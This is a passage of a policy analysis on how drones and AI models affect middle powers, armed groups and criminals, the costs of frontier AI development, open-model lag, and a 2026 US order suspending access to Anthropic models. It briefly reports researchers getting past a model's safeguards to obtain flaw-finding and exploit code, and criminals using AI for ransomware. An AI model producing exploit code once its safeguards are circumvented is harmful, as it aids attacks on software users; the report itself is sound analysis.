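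Researchers also tend to study wars that are famous for their drones. Calcara and Gilli, for example, chose Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh because enthusiasts considered them the best evidence for a drone revolution, so finding little support there would count heavily against the idea. But their study appeared in 2022, before either side in Ukraine was making drones by the million, and it offers little evidence about weapons cheap enough to lose in such numbers.

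The effect of foreign help is harder to separate out. Turkey provided much of the organisation behind Azerbaijan's campaign. The European Union paid out 1.2 billion euros to Ukraine for drones and missiles in a single instalment in October 2026, and Russia's drone factories use Chinese materials. A middle power without such partners could buy the same drones and get much less from them.

Comparisons within a war, or between wars fought with the same weapon, come closest to isolating the effect of drones. The TB2's record in Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh suggests that the enemy's air defence matters more than the drone. Russia's slower advance in 2026 suggests that very large numbers of drones can hold a front, but the loss of Starlink that year makes it impossible to say how much of the slowdown the drones caused.

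Geography also limits how far these lessons apply. FPV drones suit Ukraine because the front moves slowly and supplies arrive by road. The US Marine Corps, which expects to fight from remote islands, chose loitering munitions that cost far more, partly because it can't carry thousands of drones or train enough pilots. For the small coastal state, Ukraine's attacks on ships are a better guide than its trench warfare, because an invasion fleet would be out of range of most FPV drones until it neared the shore. In November 2026, Ukrainian naval drones struck a Russian warship in the Libyan port of Benghazi. The strike suggests that a state without a large navy can threaten warships even far from home, although a single ship in port is a much easier target than an escorted fleet that expects an attack.

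## What armed groups, criminals and small firms gain

Ukraine and Azerbaijan could pay for their drones with taxes, oil money or foreign aid. Armed groups, criminals and small AI companies have much less to spend and want the technology for different reasons.

An armed group is hard to deter because it usually controls little territory, so its enemy has few cities or power stations to threaten in return. But it also depends on commercial goods that a supplier or customs officer can stop, and a stronger government may destroy it once it attracts attention. Displaying a new weapon, as a state might do to deter its neighbours, may only bring that attack sooner.

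### Counting the groups that use drones

*How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* (Schwartz, Chin and Bartos, 2025) cites data showing that the number of non-state groups attacking with drones rose from six in 2018 to 91 in 2023, while the number of states using drones rose from 16 to 40. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) counted 469 groups that had used drones in attacks at least once in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025.

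The 91 covers a single year and the 469 is a running total, so the number of users did not grow fivefold in two years. ACLED's total also includes gangs and small militias. Myanmar alone has hundreds of resistance groups, so one war may account for a large share of the total. The rise is easier to see in Colombia, where ACLED recorded one drone attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). The defence ministry's figures rise even faster, from none to 333.

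Many groups still use drones rarely and crudely. The most active in West Africa is JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. It made 187 drone attacks between September 2023 and mid-November 2026, or about five a month, according to *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026). One recorded attack may involve several drones. United Nations sanctions monitors reported in August 2026 that JNIM mostly dropped improvised munitions from modified commercial drones. The monitors found no fibre-optic drones or swarm attacks among the three main jihadist affiliates in the region, according to La Región's *El yihadismo bate récords de víctimas en África con drones* (2026).

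But even an unarmed drone can be valuable. In February 2026 about 40 Islamic State fighters used drones to scout and coordinate a raid on the airport at Niamey, the capital of Niger. They destroyed two light aircraft, a fighter jet and a helicopter. Corey-Boulet and colleagues conclude that insurgents have ended governments' air superiority in the region. That seems too strong, because La Región attributes about 80 percent of recent deaths from air and drone attacks to conventional bombing, which the insurgents cannot do.

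### Starting, joining and prolonging civil wars

Schwartz and colleagues argue that drones make civil wars easier to start, easier for foreign states to join and harder to end.

Cheap drones should make rebellion look more feasible, because rebels who could never afford an air force can now attack from the air. A commercial drone costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars, while a military helicopter costs several million. But drones did not start the wars in Myanmar, Sudan or eastern Congo. Myanmar's war followed a military coup in February 2021, and the resistance's first reported drone attack came that December. Sudan's war began in 2023 as a power struggle between the army and a paramilitary force, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF). In Congo, the Rwandan-backed rebel group M23 resumed fighting in late 2021, before drones became common there. A proper test of whether drones encourage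 rebellion would also have to include groups that considered rebelling and decided against it.

Myanmar is better evidence that drones help a weak rebellion grow. By mid-2025 resistance groups had carried out more than 2,100 drone strikes in over 600 places, according to ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025). In late 2023 an alliance of ethnic armies used large numbers of drones in an offensive that captured much of northern Shan state. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) attributes the rapid spread of drones in Myanmar to commercial parts, freely available knowledge, improvised production and networks through which groups taught each other.

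The evidence for the second claim, about foreign intervention, is stronger. A government that supplies drones spends little and puts none of its own pilots at risk. In Sudan, a UN mission found grounds to believe that people and companies in the UAE and three other countries had supplied the RSF with weapons, training and foreign personnel. The UAE denies involvement. Daily Sabah's *External support sustaining Sudan war, war crimes* reports that the mission also said up to 2,000 Colombian contractors had helped the RSF operate and maintain drones and other advanced weapons. ACLED says in The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026) that the army's drone technology comes from Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt. The number of contractors supports Gilli and Gilli's point that advanced drones need many people.

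Armed groups need less help to use simpler drones. Separatists in Mali say that Ukrainians gave them a 30-day course in 2023, and they first used attack drones about ten months later, against Malian and Russian forces. Ukraine denies supporting illegal armed groups in the region.

M23 captured the eastern Congolese cities of Goma and Bukavu in early 2025. Many experts believe it could not have done so without its drones, according to allAfrica's *Have Drones Given M23 a Regular Army's Reach in Eastern DR Congo?*. The same article cites UN estimates that Rwanda had as many as 18,000 soldiers in the cities' two provinces by December 2025. A force that large could explain much of M23's success.

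Sudan is the clearest example of the third effect, on the length of wars. The RSF began the war without an air force, while the army had fighter aircraft. Drones have since let the RSF strike far behind the front. In just over two weeks in October and November 2026, 29 strikes that the UN human rights office attributed to the RSF hit electricity and fuel sites in 11 states. allAfrica's *Drones The Major Cause of Sudan's Civilian Deaths in 2026, Says UN* (2026) reports that the office documented more than 2,230 civilian deaths from January to October, nearly three quarters of them from drones. Drones have clearly made the war more destructive. How much they have prolonged it is harder to tell, because both sides also receive other weapons and money from abroad.

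Syria shows that rebels with drones can also win quickly. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham began making its own drones in 2019, and in December 2024 it led an offensive that overthrew the government in less than two weeks. By then, the government's Russian and Iranian allies were too busy elsewhere to save it.

### Governments that gained more

Ethiopia's government used drones to push back Tigrayan fighters advancing on the capital in 2021. ECFR's *Deadly skies* (2025) describes the drones as decisive in stopping that advance, but much less effective at driving rebels out of their strongholds. It also warns that drones can make a government too confident of victory to negotiate.

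In Myanmar, the army fell behind its opponents in using drones and then copied them. It formed a drone unit in 2024 with Chinese and Russian training, and installed jammers at almost all its major bases. It also asked China to block exports of drone parts to the resistance. An agricultural drone that rebels could convert for combat cost about $3,000 in 2023 and $6,250 by 2025. One small group told ACLED that it had gone back to fighting on the ground after jammers brought down seven of its drones. The army also kept its jets, and made 1,134 airstrikes in the first five months of 2025, up from 640 in the same months of 2024.

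Drones only partly explain the army's recovery. War on the Rocks' *Misreading Myanmar's War* gives more weight to divisions within the resistance, ammunition shortages and Chinese pressure on the ethnic armies that supplied it. The resistance captured the town of Falam in April 2025 but lost it a year later. Its retreating troops blamed a lack of ammunition. The resistance can still do damage. In September 2026 six drones attacked an air base that shares a runway with Mandalay's international airport, and the airport was still closed two days later, according to AGC Communication News' *MYANMAR. La Giunta perde la superiorità aerea*.

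Congo's army bought nine Chinese CH-4 drones in late 2023 for an estimated $150 million. M23 rebels disabled or destroyed several with jammers and missiles that the UN says came from Rwanda. The army seems to have bought more since, and one of its long-range drones killed M23's spokesman in February 2026, according to allAfrica's *Comment les drones se sont imposés dans le conflit* (2026). M23's capture of valuable territory has also given the army more to attack. The army has struck the Rubaya mines, which UN experts estimate earn M23 $800,000 a month.

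The broadest evidence that governments benefit from armed drones comes from *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?* (Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2022). It covers the 18 countries that had armed drones between 2001 and 2019, and finds that having a programme was associated with significantly less terrorism. The data end just as armed groups were starting to acquire drones, so the result may not hold where both sides have them. *The Myth of the Gamechanger* (Megatrends Afrika, 2025) compares Mali, Chad and Sudan and concludes that the effect depends on whether both sides have drones, how they fight and the terrain.

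### What AI models add

A general AI model is even easier to get than a drone, since a user needs only an account or a download. Anthropic (2025) reported that criminals with few technical skills were already using AI to develop ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Such work would previously have required years of training.

A year later, Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) described operations by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals. In one, Chinese undergraduates were producing tools for breaking into software. According to CyberScoop, the report concludes that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic found that orchestration, the ability to organise AI tools into a larger operation,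 had replaced technical skill as what distinguished the most dangerous users.

These reports cover only misuse of Anthropic's own models that the company noticed and stopped, so they are weak evidence about how much criminals earn from AI. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that the most capable attackers may choose open-weight models or other suppliers to avoid detection. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cyber skills, but their developers cannot cut off a criminal's access.

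Criminals may gain more from these models than rebels do, because they want money rather than territory. Extortion, a form of compellence, avoids some of the problems that make threats between states fail. The victim can pay quietly, and usually cannot find the criminal to retaliate. But a model that every criminal can use gives none of them an advantage over the others, and defenders can use it too.

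Armed groups have shown interest in AI too. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* mentions attempts to develop weapons software and cases with links to Yemen, but neither is evidence of an advantage in battle. A group like the one that lost seven drones to jammers would probably gain more from AI terminal guidance than from a frontier model.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the limits of money

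Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, is the standard example of how a rich organisation can fail at advanced weapons. In the early 1990s it had thousands of followers, including science graduates, and most estimates put its assets in the hundreds of millions of dollars. It tried to make biological weapons and released what it produced several times, apparently without making anyone ill. Its chemists produced sarin, a nerve agent, but the factory it built to make sarin by the tonne never worked properly.

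In March 1995, expecting a police raid, Aum Shinrikyo hurriedly made an impure batch of sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Police raided its compounds two days later, and Japan eventually executed the group's leader and twelve other members.

Richard Danzig and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security interviewed imprisoned Aum members and concluded that the group's strict hierarchy made it easy to start and fund weapons programmes but distorted how the group developed and assessed them. Secrecy also made it harder to consult outside specialists or test anything openly.

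AI may now supply the expertise that such a group lacks. A capable model could help its members understand why something had failed, and they could consult it without bringing anyone else into the plot. This could have changed the outcome for Aum if it failed mainly for lack of knowledge, but might have made little difference if the main problem was a leader who valued loyalty above competence. Someone would also still have to do the laboratory work, whereas a model can do much of the work of a cyberattack itself. The rise in AI-assisted hacking is therefore weak evidence that AI will make biological or chemical weapons equally accessible.

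Myanmar's resistance learned under much better conditions than Aum, with territory where it could experiment and organisations that passed on what worked. Even so, a 24-drone attack on military bases in November 2024 took nearly a year to plan, and the groups involved lost a dozen drones in the trials and the attack. AI will probably help groups like these more than it would have helped Aum, because they can test its advice and correct their mistakes.

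### Small AI firms

Small AI companies rarely have the money to compete at the frontier, and even those that give their models away struggle to find users. Lambert, who develops open models at the American research institute Ai2, writes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) that only the most successful open models get much use. Lambert expects this to push many small and medium-sized developers into niches or other lines of business. Companies want small, cheap models that they can run privately and that do one repetitive job very well, but few such models exist.

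The earlier calculation of how a manufacturer and an AI laboratory would divide their gains also shows why a small firm can profit from specialising. Suppose the firm's model is worth 100 to a customer and the firm has no other buyer. If the customer could get 90 from a free rival model, the extra value is 10, and an equal split gives the firm 5. If the firm specialises in a task where its model is still worth 100 but the best free model is worth 40, it gets 30.

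A small developer can gain a different kind of influence by releasing its model openly. Researchers and other companies may build on the model, and Lambert expects governments that want sovereign AI to start from open models because they have no other realistic option. The developer could sell these users support or custom versions, but it cannot threaten to withdraw a model they have already downloaded, which limits its leverage over them.

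A small firm's niche may not last, because the best closed models keep getting better at valuable tasks. The firm can profit from its temporary advantage by selling itself to a larger company, but its home country may then lose out, as Britain did when Google bought DeepMind.

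## What it costs to reach the frontier and stay there

A government can raise far more money than a small AI firm, so it might be able to afford to reach the frontier. The research leading up to a frontier model costs several times as much as the final training run that produces it, though people who discuss the price often mean only the run. A state that wants to stay at the frontier has to pay for both again with each new generation of models.

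### The training run and the research behind it

In a final training run, thousands of chips process huge amounts of data for weeks or months. Before it begins, researchers test ideas on smaller models, generate artificial data and train models that they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares spending on the final runs with spending on this earlier work at three companies. The figures for OpenAI come from an earlier estimate, and those for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, come from what the companies disclosed when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

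| Company and period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

A ministry that budgeted only for the final training run would have between a tenth and a quarter of the money it needed for computing. These shares are rough because Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each run mainly from the number of calculations it took, assuming that chips usually ran at 15 to 35 percent of their top speed and cost $1.50 to $3 an hour. One MiniMax video model, Hailuo 02, may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. If MiniMax's video models are excluded, the final runs' share of its computing spending falls to about 12 percent.

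A state that doesn't aim for the frontier can train a model cheaply. Two Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released the Apertus model in September 2025. Training it took more than 10 million chip-hours on public machines, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy*. At the same hourly prices, that much computing would cost roughly $15 million to $30 million.

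A widely quoted 2024 estimate from Epoch AI put the growth in frontier training costs at about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts it higher, at 3.5-fold a year, and finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Costs rise more slowly than computing because each dollar spent on chips buys about 49 percent more performance every year. A treasury budgeting three years ahead would expect its bill to grow 14-fold at the older rate and 43-fold at the newer one.

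### Chips, power and people

A data centre that draws one gigawatt, enough to power about a million American homes, costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Servers make up 60 percent of its total cost of ownership. A middle power would have to compete for them with very rich companies. Moody's forecasts that Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave will make capital investments of $785 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, as Kwon reports in *AI's biggest profits may not go to model builders* (2026).

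Even developers with enough money may have to wait for electricity. They can build a gigawatt data centre in about two years, but The Economist's *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China* puts the average wait for a grid connection at three years in Britain and India and three and a half in Germany and South Korea, against two in the United States. It cites a Carnegie Endowment calculation that a nine-month delay harms the economics of a data centre nearly as much as doubling its lifetime electricity bill. A government that bought its chips at the start of a three-and-a-half-year wait would also install old hardware, since on Epoch AI's trend the same money would by then buy four times the performance.

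Experienced researchers cost less than data centres but may be harder to get. The website Neuron Makers cites press reports that Meta offered some researchers packages worth more than $100 million over several years, and one person about $1.5 billion over six. A government project that hired 500 people at an average of $10 million a year would have an annual payroll of $5 billion, about an eighth of the price of a one-gigawatt data centre. But it would have to bid against Anthropic, which earns roughly $14 million in revenue per employee, and OpenAI, which earns $6.5 million. Both can afford to match most offers, and few governments could defend such salaries in parliament.

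### What the leading companies spend and lose

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic rents part of this capacity from SpaceX for nearly $1.25 billion a month, according to Techopedia. SpaceX also develops its own models, and Leicht takes SpaceX's decision to rent out computing power as a sign that companies see no business case for being second-best.

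Customers pay for much of this. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November 2026. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web, so its customers covered a little under half of its costs. A state project would start with no customers, so the state would have to pay all of the costs itself.

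A developer close to the frontier might still not win many customers. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, although some of their models are only months behind. Kwon, who heads a South Korean economic research institute, argues that AI is expensive to invent and relatively easy to imitate. Developers have to pay the fixed costs again for each new generation of models, every query costs money to answer, and users can switch models fairly easily. Kwon therefore expects much of the industry's profit to go to companies that don't build the models. The argument would fail if one company reached superintelligence far ahead of the rest.

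The Economist calls a state-backed effort to catch up with American frontier models "doomed". OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised well over $100 billion, and it considers any effort that spends much less not credible. It also doubts that governments can manage such research, citing Quaero, a largely forgotten Franco-German rival to Google announced in 2005. One failed search engine is weak evidence about governments in general. The budget comparison is stronger evidence, but it applies only to states that want to match the leaders, since Chinese developers have come fairly close with far less money.

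### Staying at the frontier

A group of middle powers may be able to reach the frontier once, but staying there is harder. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) concluded that Europe and similar economies could probably produce frontier models within a few years by pooling the computing capacity they had, planned or could realistically obtain. It added that keeping up would probably take much more investment.

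A hypothetical state spends $1 billion on a training run today and exactly matches the frontier. It could then stop, spend the same amount every year, or keep level with the leaders. The table applies Epoch AI's growth rates to each choice.

| Years later | Computing behind the original model, as a share of the frontier's | Computing that another $1 billion buys, as a share of the frontier's | Budget needed to keep level |
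|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | $1 billion |
| 1 | 20% | 30% | $3.5 billion |
| 2 | 4% | 9% | $12 billion |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.6% | $43 billion |

Two years after a model reaches the frontier, new frontier models are trained with 25 times as much compute. Spending the same amount on training every year helps only a little, because chips improve much more slowly than training runs grow.

These rates may not last, because training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely, and the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. If frontier training also slowed to that rate, the original model would still have 16 percent of the frontier's training computing after two years. That percentage doesn't measure how useful the older model is. Better methods let a later model do more with the same computing, but the older model can still do everything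 it did when it was new.

Chips need replacing too, even if they still work, because newer ones do far more with the same electricity and floor space. If servers last five years and make up 60 percent of the $38 billion cost of building a gigawatt data centre, replacing them costs about $4.6 billion a year, five times the data centre's running costs.

A frontier project also has to protect its model's parameters from theft. To keep out foreign intelligence services, the project would have to isolate its computers from the internet, vet its staff and let very few people handle the parameters. These measures slow research. They would be hardest to apply in a project run jointly by allies, because its staff and sites would be spread across several countries that would all have to accept its security rules.

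The upkeep of military models depends more on the enemy than on other developers. If an army's software recognises propeller drones and the enemy switches to jet drones, as Russia did in 2026, engineers have to collect and label pictures of the new drones and retrain the software. Then they have to check that it doesn't mistake friendly aircraft for targets, and load it onto every interceptor. Computing for such a small model is cheap, but the pictures are harder to get, and a country at peace may have to ask an ally for them. Its trained staff may also leave for better-paid civilian jobs, and then it can't update the software.

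### An allied project for $500 billion

Leicht estimates that an allied frontier project would cost about $500 billion over four years, but calls this an educated guess. Leicht told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the project would need something like 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips. Epoch AI measures data centre capacity in older H100 chips, and one Blackwell chip does the work of more than two H100s, so the project would need at least four times the capacity of the largest known data centre.

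The data-centre figures give a rough idea of what this hardware would cost. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 3 million of them need 6 gigawatts. At $38 billion a gigawatt, the data centres would cost $228 billion, and running them for four years would cost up to $22 billion more. So the first set of hardware would take about half of the $500 billion. The rest would have to cover researchers, data, security and newer chips. It might also have to cover buying out other customers' contracts, which Leicht thinks would be necessary because Nvidia has few chips to spare.

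The yearly average is $125 billion. The European Union, Canada and Australia, the most likely founders, have a combined GDP of roughly $25 trillion, so the project would cost them about 0.5 percent of GDP a year. If Britain, Japan and South Korea joined, the share would fall to around 0.35 percent. The Manhattan Project peaked at about 0.4 percent of American GDP, according to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*. The coalition could clearly afford this for four years if its members considered it vital. But America as a whole is spending far more. Mint's *The AI build-out is becoming the biggest economic bet in US history* gives a projection of $10.3 trillion for data centres and related infrastructure from 2025 to 2032, or 3.6 percent of GDP a year.

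It's less clear that $500 billion would be enough. Anthropic is already spending close to $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure, and that spending has so far grown fourfold a year. Even if it grew only 1.6-fold a year from now on, it would total nearly $500 billion over four years. If it doubled every year, it would total about $870 billion. This comparison somewhat overstates the project's costs, because much of Anthropic's spending goes on serving customers, and a project that mainly served governments would need less capacity for that.

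Leicht expects each six months of negotiation to add at least $100 billion, or 20 percent, to the project's cost. This estimate may be too low, because training costs that rise 3.5-fold a year nearly double in six months. Building data centres would take another two years, so the project would at first have to rent computing power, mostly from the companies it was trying to catch up with.

A four-year budget also doesn't cover the fifth year, when the project would still have to keep up with the frontier. The project could create problems for other parts of government too. Leicht warns that the United States might respond with tariffs or by sharing less intelligence, which would hurt exporters and armed forces. Washington could also block the project's access to chips or to American coding agents, AI systems that write much of the software at frontier companies. Leicht proposes threatening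 to withhold chip-making equipment in response, but guywj argues that the Netherlands got almost no leverage from ASML in negotiations over export controls, because the United States could apply pressure in many other areas.

The United States could also advance the frontier while others try to catch up. Epoch AI calculated that an American national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. Epoch AI did not predict such a project, but a serious allied attempt to reach the frontier would make one more likely.

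Sales to governments and domestic firms would recover some of the money, but Leicht doesn't expect them to cover the cost, and compares the project to a warplane, which a state buys because it needs one, not to make money. The comparison is reasonable for the first purchase, but a warplane stays useful for decades, while a frontier model has 4 percent of the leaders' computing after two years, as the table above shows.

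### Following a few months behind

The cheap alternative is to use open-weight models and accept being behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. By May 2026 the lag was four months. In October 2026, when the best open model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the lag in cyber skills was six to seven months. It was about seven months in a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

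The lag depends heavily on how researchers measure it. The four-month figure comes from Epoch AI's index of general capability, where the gap averaged 8 points. The frontier rises by about 14 points a year, so at a steady pace 8 points would take nearly seven months. The two estimates may differ partly because closed models improve in jumps. An open model can match a score that the leaders passed only four months ago and still be far below their newest release.

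In mid-2026, open models were roughly eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions, compared with four to six months on tests with public questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes their models look better than they are. Some of the difference may also come from the testing itself, because testers often protect their questions by running Chinese models on other companies' servers, which sometimes reduces performance.

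Followers need much less computing than leaders to reach a similar level. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, used about 5.8 × 10^24 operations in training and scored 148 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150 and used about eleven times as much computing, by Epoch AI's speculative estimate. A follower can read the leaders' papers, hire their former staff and skip experiments that others have shown to fail.

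A follower can also use distillation, in which it sends a stronger model many questions and tasks, collects the replies, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic reported that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude this way. At an assumed price of ten cents per exchange, the whole set would have cost about $1.3 million, less than one percent of what MiniMax spent on research computing.

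If followers save on experiments, final training runs should take a larger share of their research budgets. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, and OpenAI and Anthropic restrict that access in their terms for anyone building a competitor. A government that distilled the model its ministries rented could lose access to it. The copy also learns only from the original's answers, so distillation alone is a poor way to overtake the original.

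A short lag between frontier and open models weakens the case for building, because the founding coalition could use an open model instead. Suppose the best AI would be worth *V* a year to the coalition, and an open model a few months behind would provide a fraction *r* of that value. The gain from building is then *V*(1 − *r*). If *r* is 0.9, a project costing $125 billion a year pays for itself only if *V* is more than $1.25 trillion, or 5 percent of the coalition's GDP. If *r* is 0.5, the threshold falls to $250 billion, or 1 percent. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, likewise concludes that second-tier states can get AI good enough for their strategic needs without developing frontier models.

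Using open models still costs money, because a state needs chips to run them. The Economist therefore recommends building data centres at home. These centres let a government process sensitive data and keep working if a foreign supplier cuts it off, and they make a threat to switch to open models more believable.

Some governments might prefer to build their own "fast follower", a model that stays a few months behind the frontier. Leicht says in the same 80,000 Hours interview that this combines two different plans. A developer that does all its own research but works more slowly spends almost as much as the leaders and never has the best product to sell. A developer that copies can spend much less, but only while it can see what the leaders are doing. An open follower would also annoy the US government, because American companies would have only a few months to sell each model before a free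 rival appeared, and every hostile state would get that rival too.

### When a few months matter

A lag of a few months is most likely to be dangerous in cyber conflict. A model that finds flaws sooner lets its owner break into systems whose defenders don't yet know they are vulnerable. But older models can do serious damage too. When programmers repair a flaw in the Firefox browser, they publish the repair before users receive the update, and an attacker can study it to find the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders may gain more from installing updates faster than from owning a better model.

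Leicht thinks that a few months' lead in cyber skills has had a limited effect so far. Such a lead may also matter little in industrial research if a new product takes two years to reach the market anyway. It would become more valuable if factories and laboratories worked much faster, because the leading country could use each discovery to make the next one sooner. Being behind hardly matters for drone guidance, which doesn't need a frontier model.

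Published comparisons may also understate the lag, because they start counting when a developer releases its model. If a company uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, an open model that appears four months behind is seven months behind the best system. Some systems have no public score at all. Epoch AI's data include an unreleased mathematical research system from Google DeepMind that does not appear on the general index. Outsiders therefore can't tell how large the hidden part of the lag is, and it is probably largest for the abilities that governments most want to keep secret.

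The supply of open models could also end. Kwon thinks China may have a good commercial reason to keep giving away models, because cheap AI increases demand for the robots and other hardware it makes. Alibaba's decision to keep its larger Qwen 4 model closed suggests that this could change. oiip expects the outcome to depend on whether companies can protect their best models from others trying to copy them. Leicht expects the lag to grow as the leaders improve faster and let fewer people see their work, according to *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), a summary of the podcast interview.

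If open releases stopped, a state could keep running the last model it had downloaded. After a year at the current pace, the gap would grow from 8 points to 22, slightly more than the difference between GPT-5 and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. To keep the gap smaller, the state would need engineers who could improve the model themselves, and it would have to hire them before the releases stopped. All of MiniMax's research computing for a year cost about a thousandth of what the allied project would spend annually. A state could easily afford a team on that scale, but MiniMax achieved much of what it did by learning from better models.

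## What happened to countries that bought, built or hosted AI

Renting a frontier model costs far less than building one, but renters depend on the supplier to keep the service running. In June 2026 the American government interrupted access to two of the most capable models, and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had to wait until September for the stronger one. The order covered every country, including those that had built their own models or hosted American data centres.

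### The order of 12 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company kept it from the public. Instead, it let selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The first users were the American and British governments and about 50 mainly American companies and other bodies, according to Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*. On 2 June Anthropic added 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Between them, Information Age and The Free Press Journal named 13 countries, including Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and South Korea. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were also reportedly due to join.

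On 9 June Anthropic released two newer models with the same underlying system. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Three days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, wherever located (News Times, 2026). Even Anthropic's foreign employees lost access. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and took effect immediately, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

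The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Some reports, including The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026), described the shutdown as an end to foreign access. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the dates on which the models came back.

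| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public, worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved American organisations |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved American organisations, with foreign partners joining later |

Two published accounts give slightly different dates. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) dates the shutdown to 13 June, and the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* dates the partial return of Mythos 5 to 30 June. Anthropic's statement of 12 June and its later timeline are better evidence of when these events happened.

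Anthropic's older models kept working during the shutdown, and some organisations kept access to Mythos Preview. The two that confirmed this, Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, are both American, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. ENISA learned that it would not get the access it had been promised. Foreign and American users all lost Fable 5 for 19 days, but the most sensitive models stayed with, or returned first to, American organisations.

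Lutnick's stated reason for the order was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the order denied allies much useful service to stop something that an adversary could already do.

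The legal procedure matters to anyone who rents a model, because it gave foreign customers no notice and no opportunity to object. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, identifies two grounds for the order. The Commerce Department can place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and it can inform a company that specific exports need a licence. S&P Global reported that the head of the department's export-control bureau told Congress the order had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one.

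A fortnight later, OpenAI's newest models were also restricted, but by a softer method. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI attributes the limit to a government request and argues that such a process should not become the long-term default. OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July, after the Commerce Department had tested them further. A White House official said that companies need no permission to release a model and that the government had given none, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

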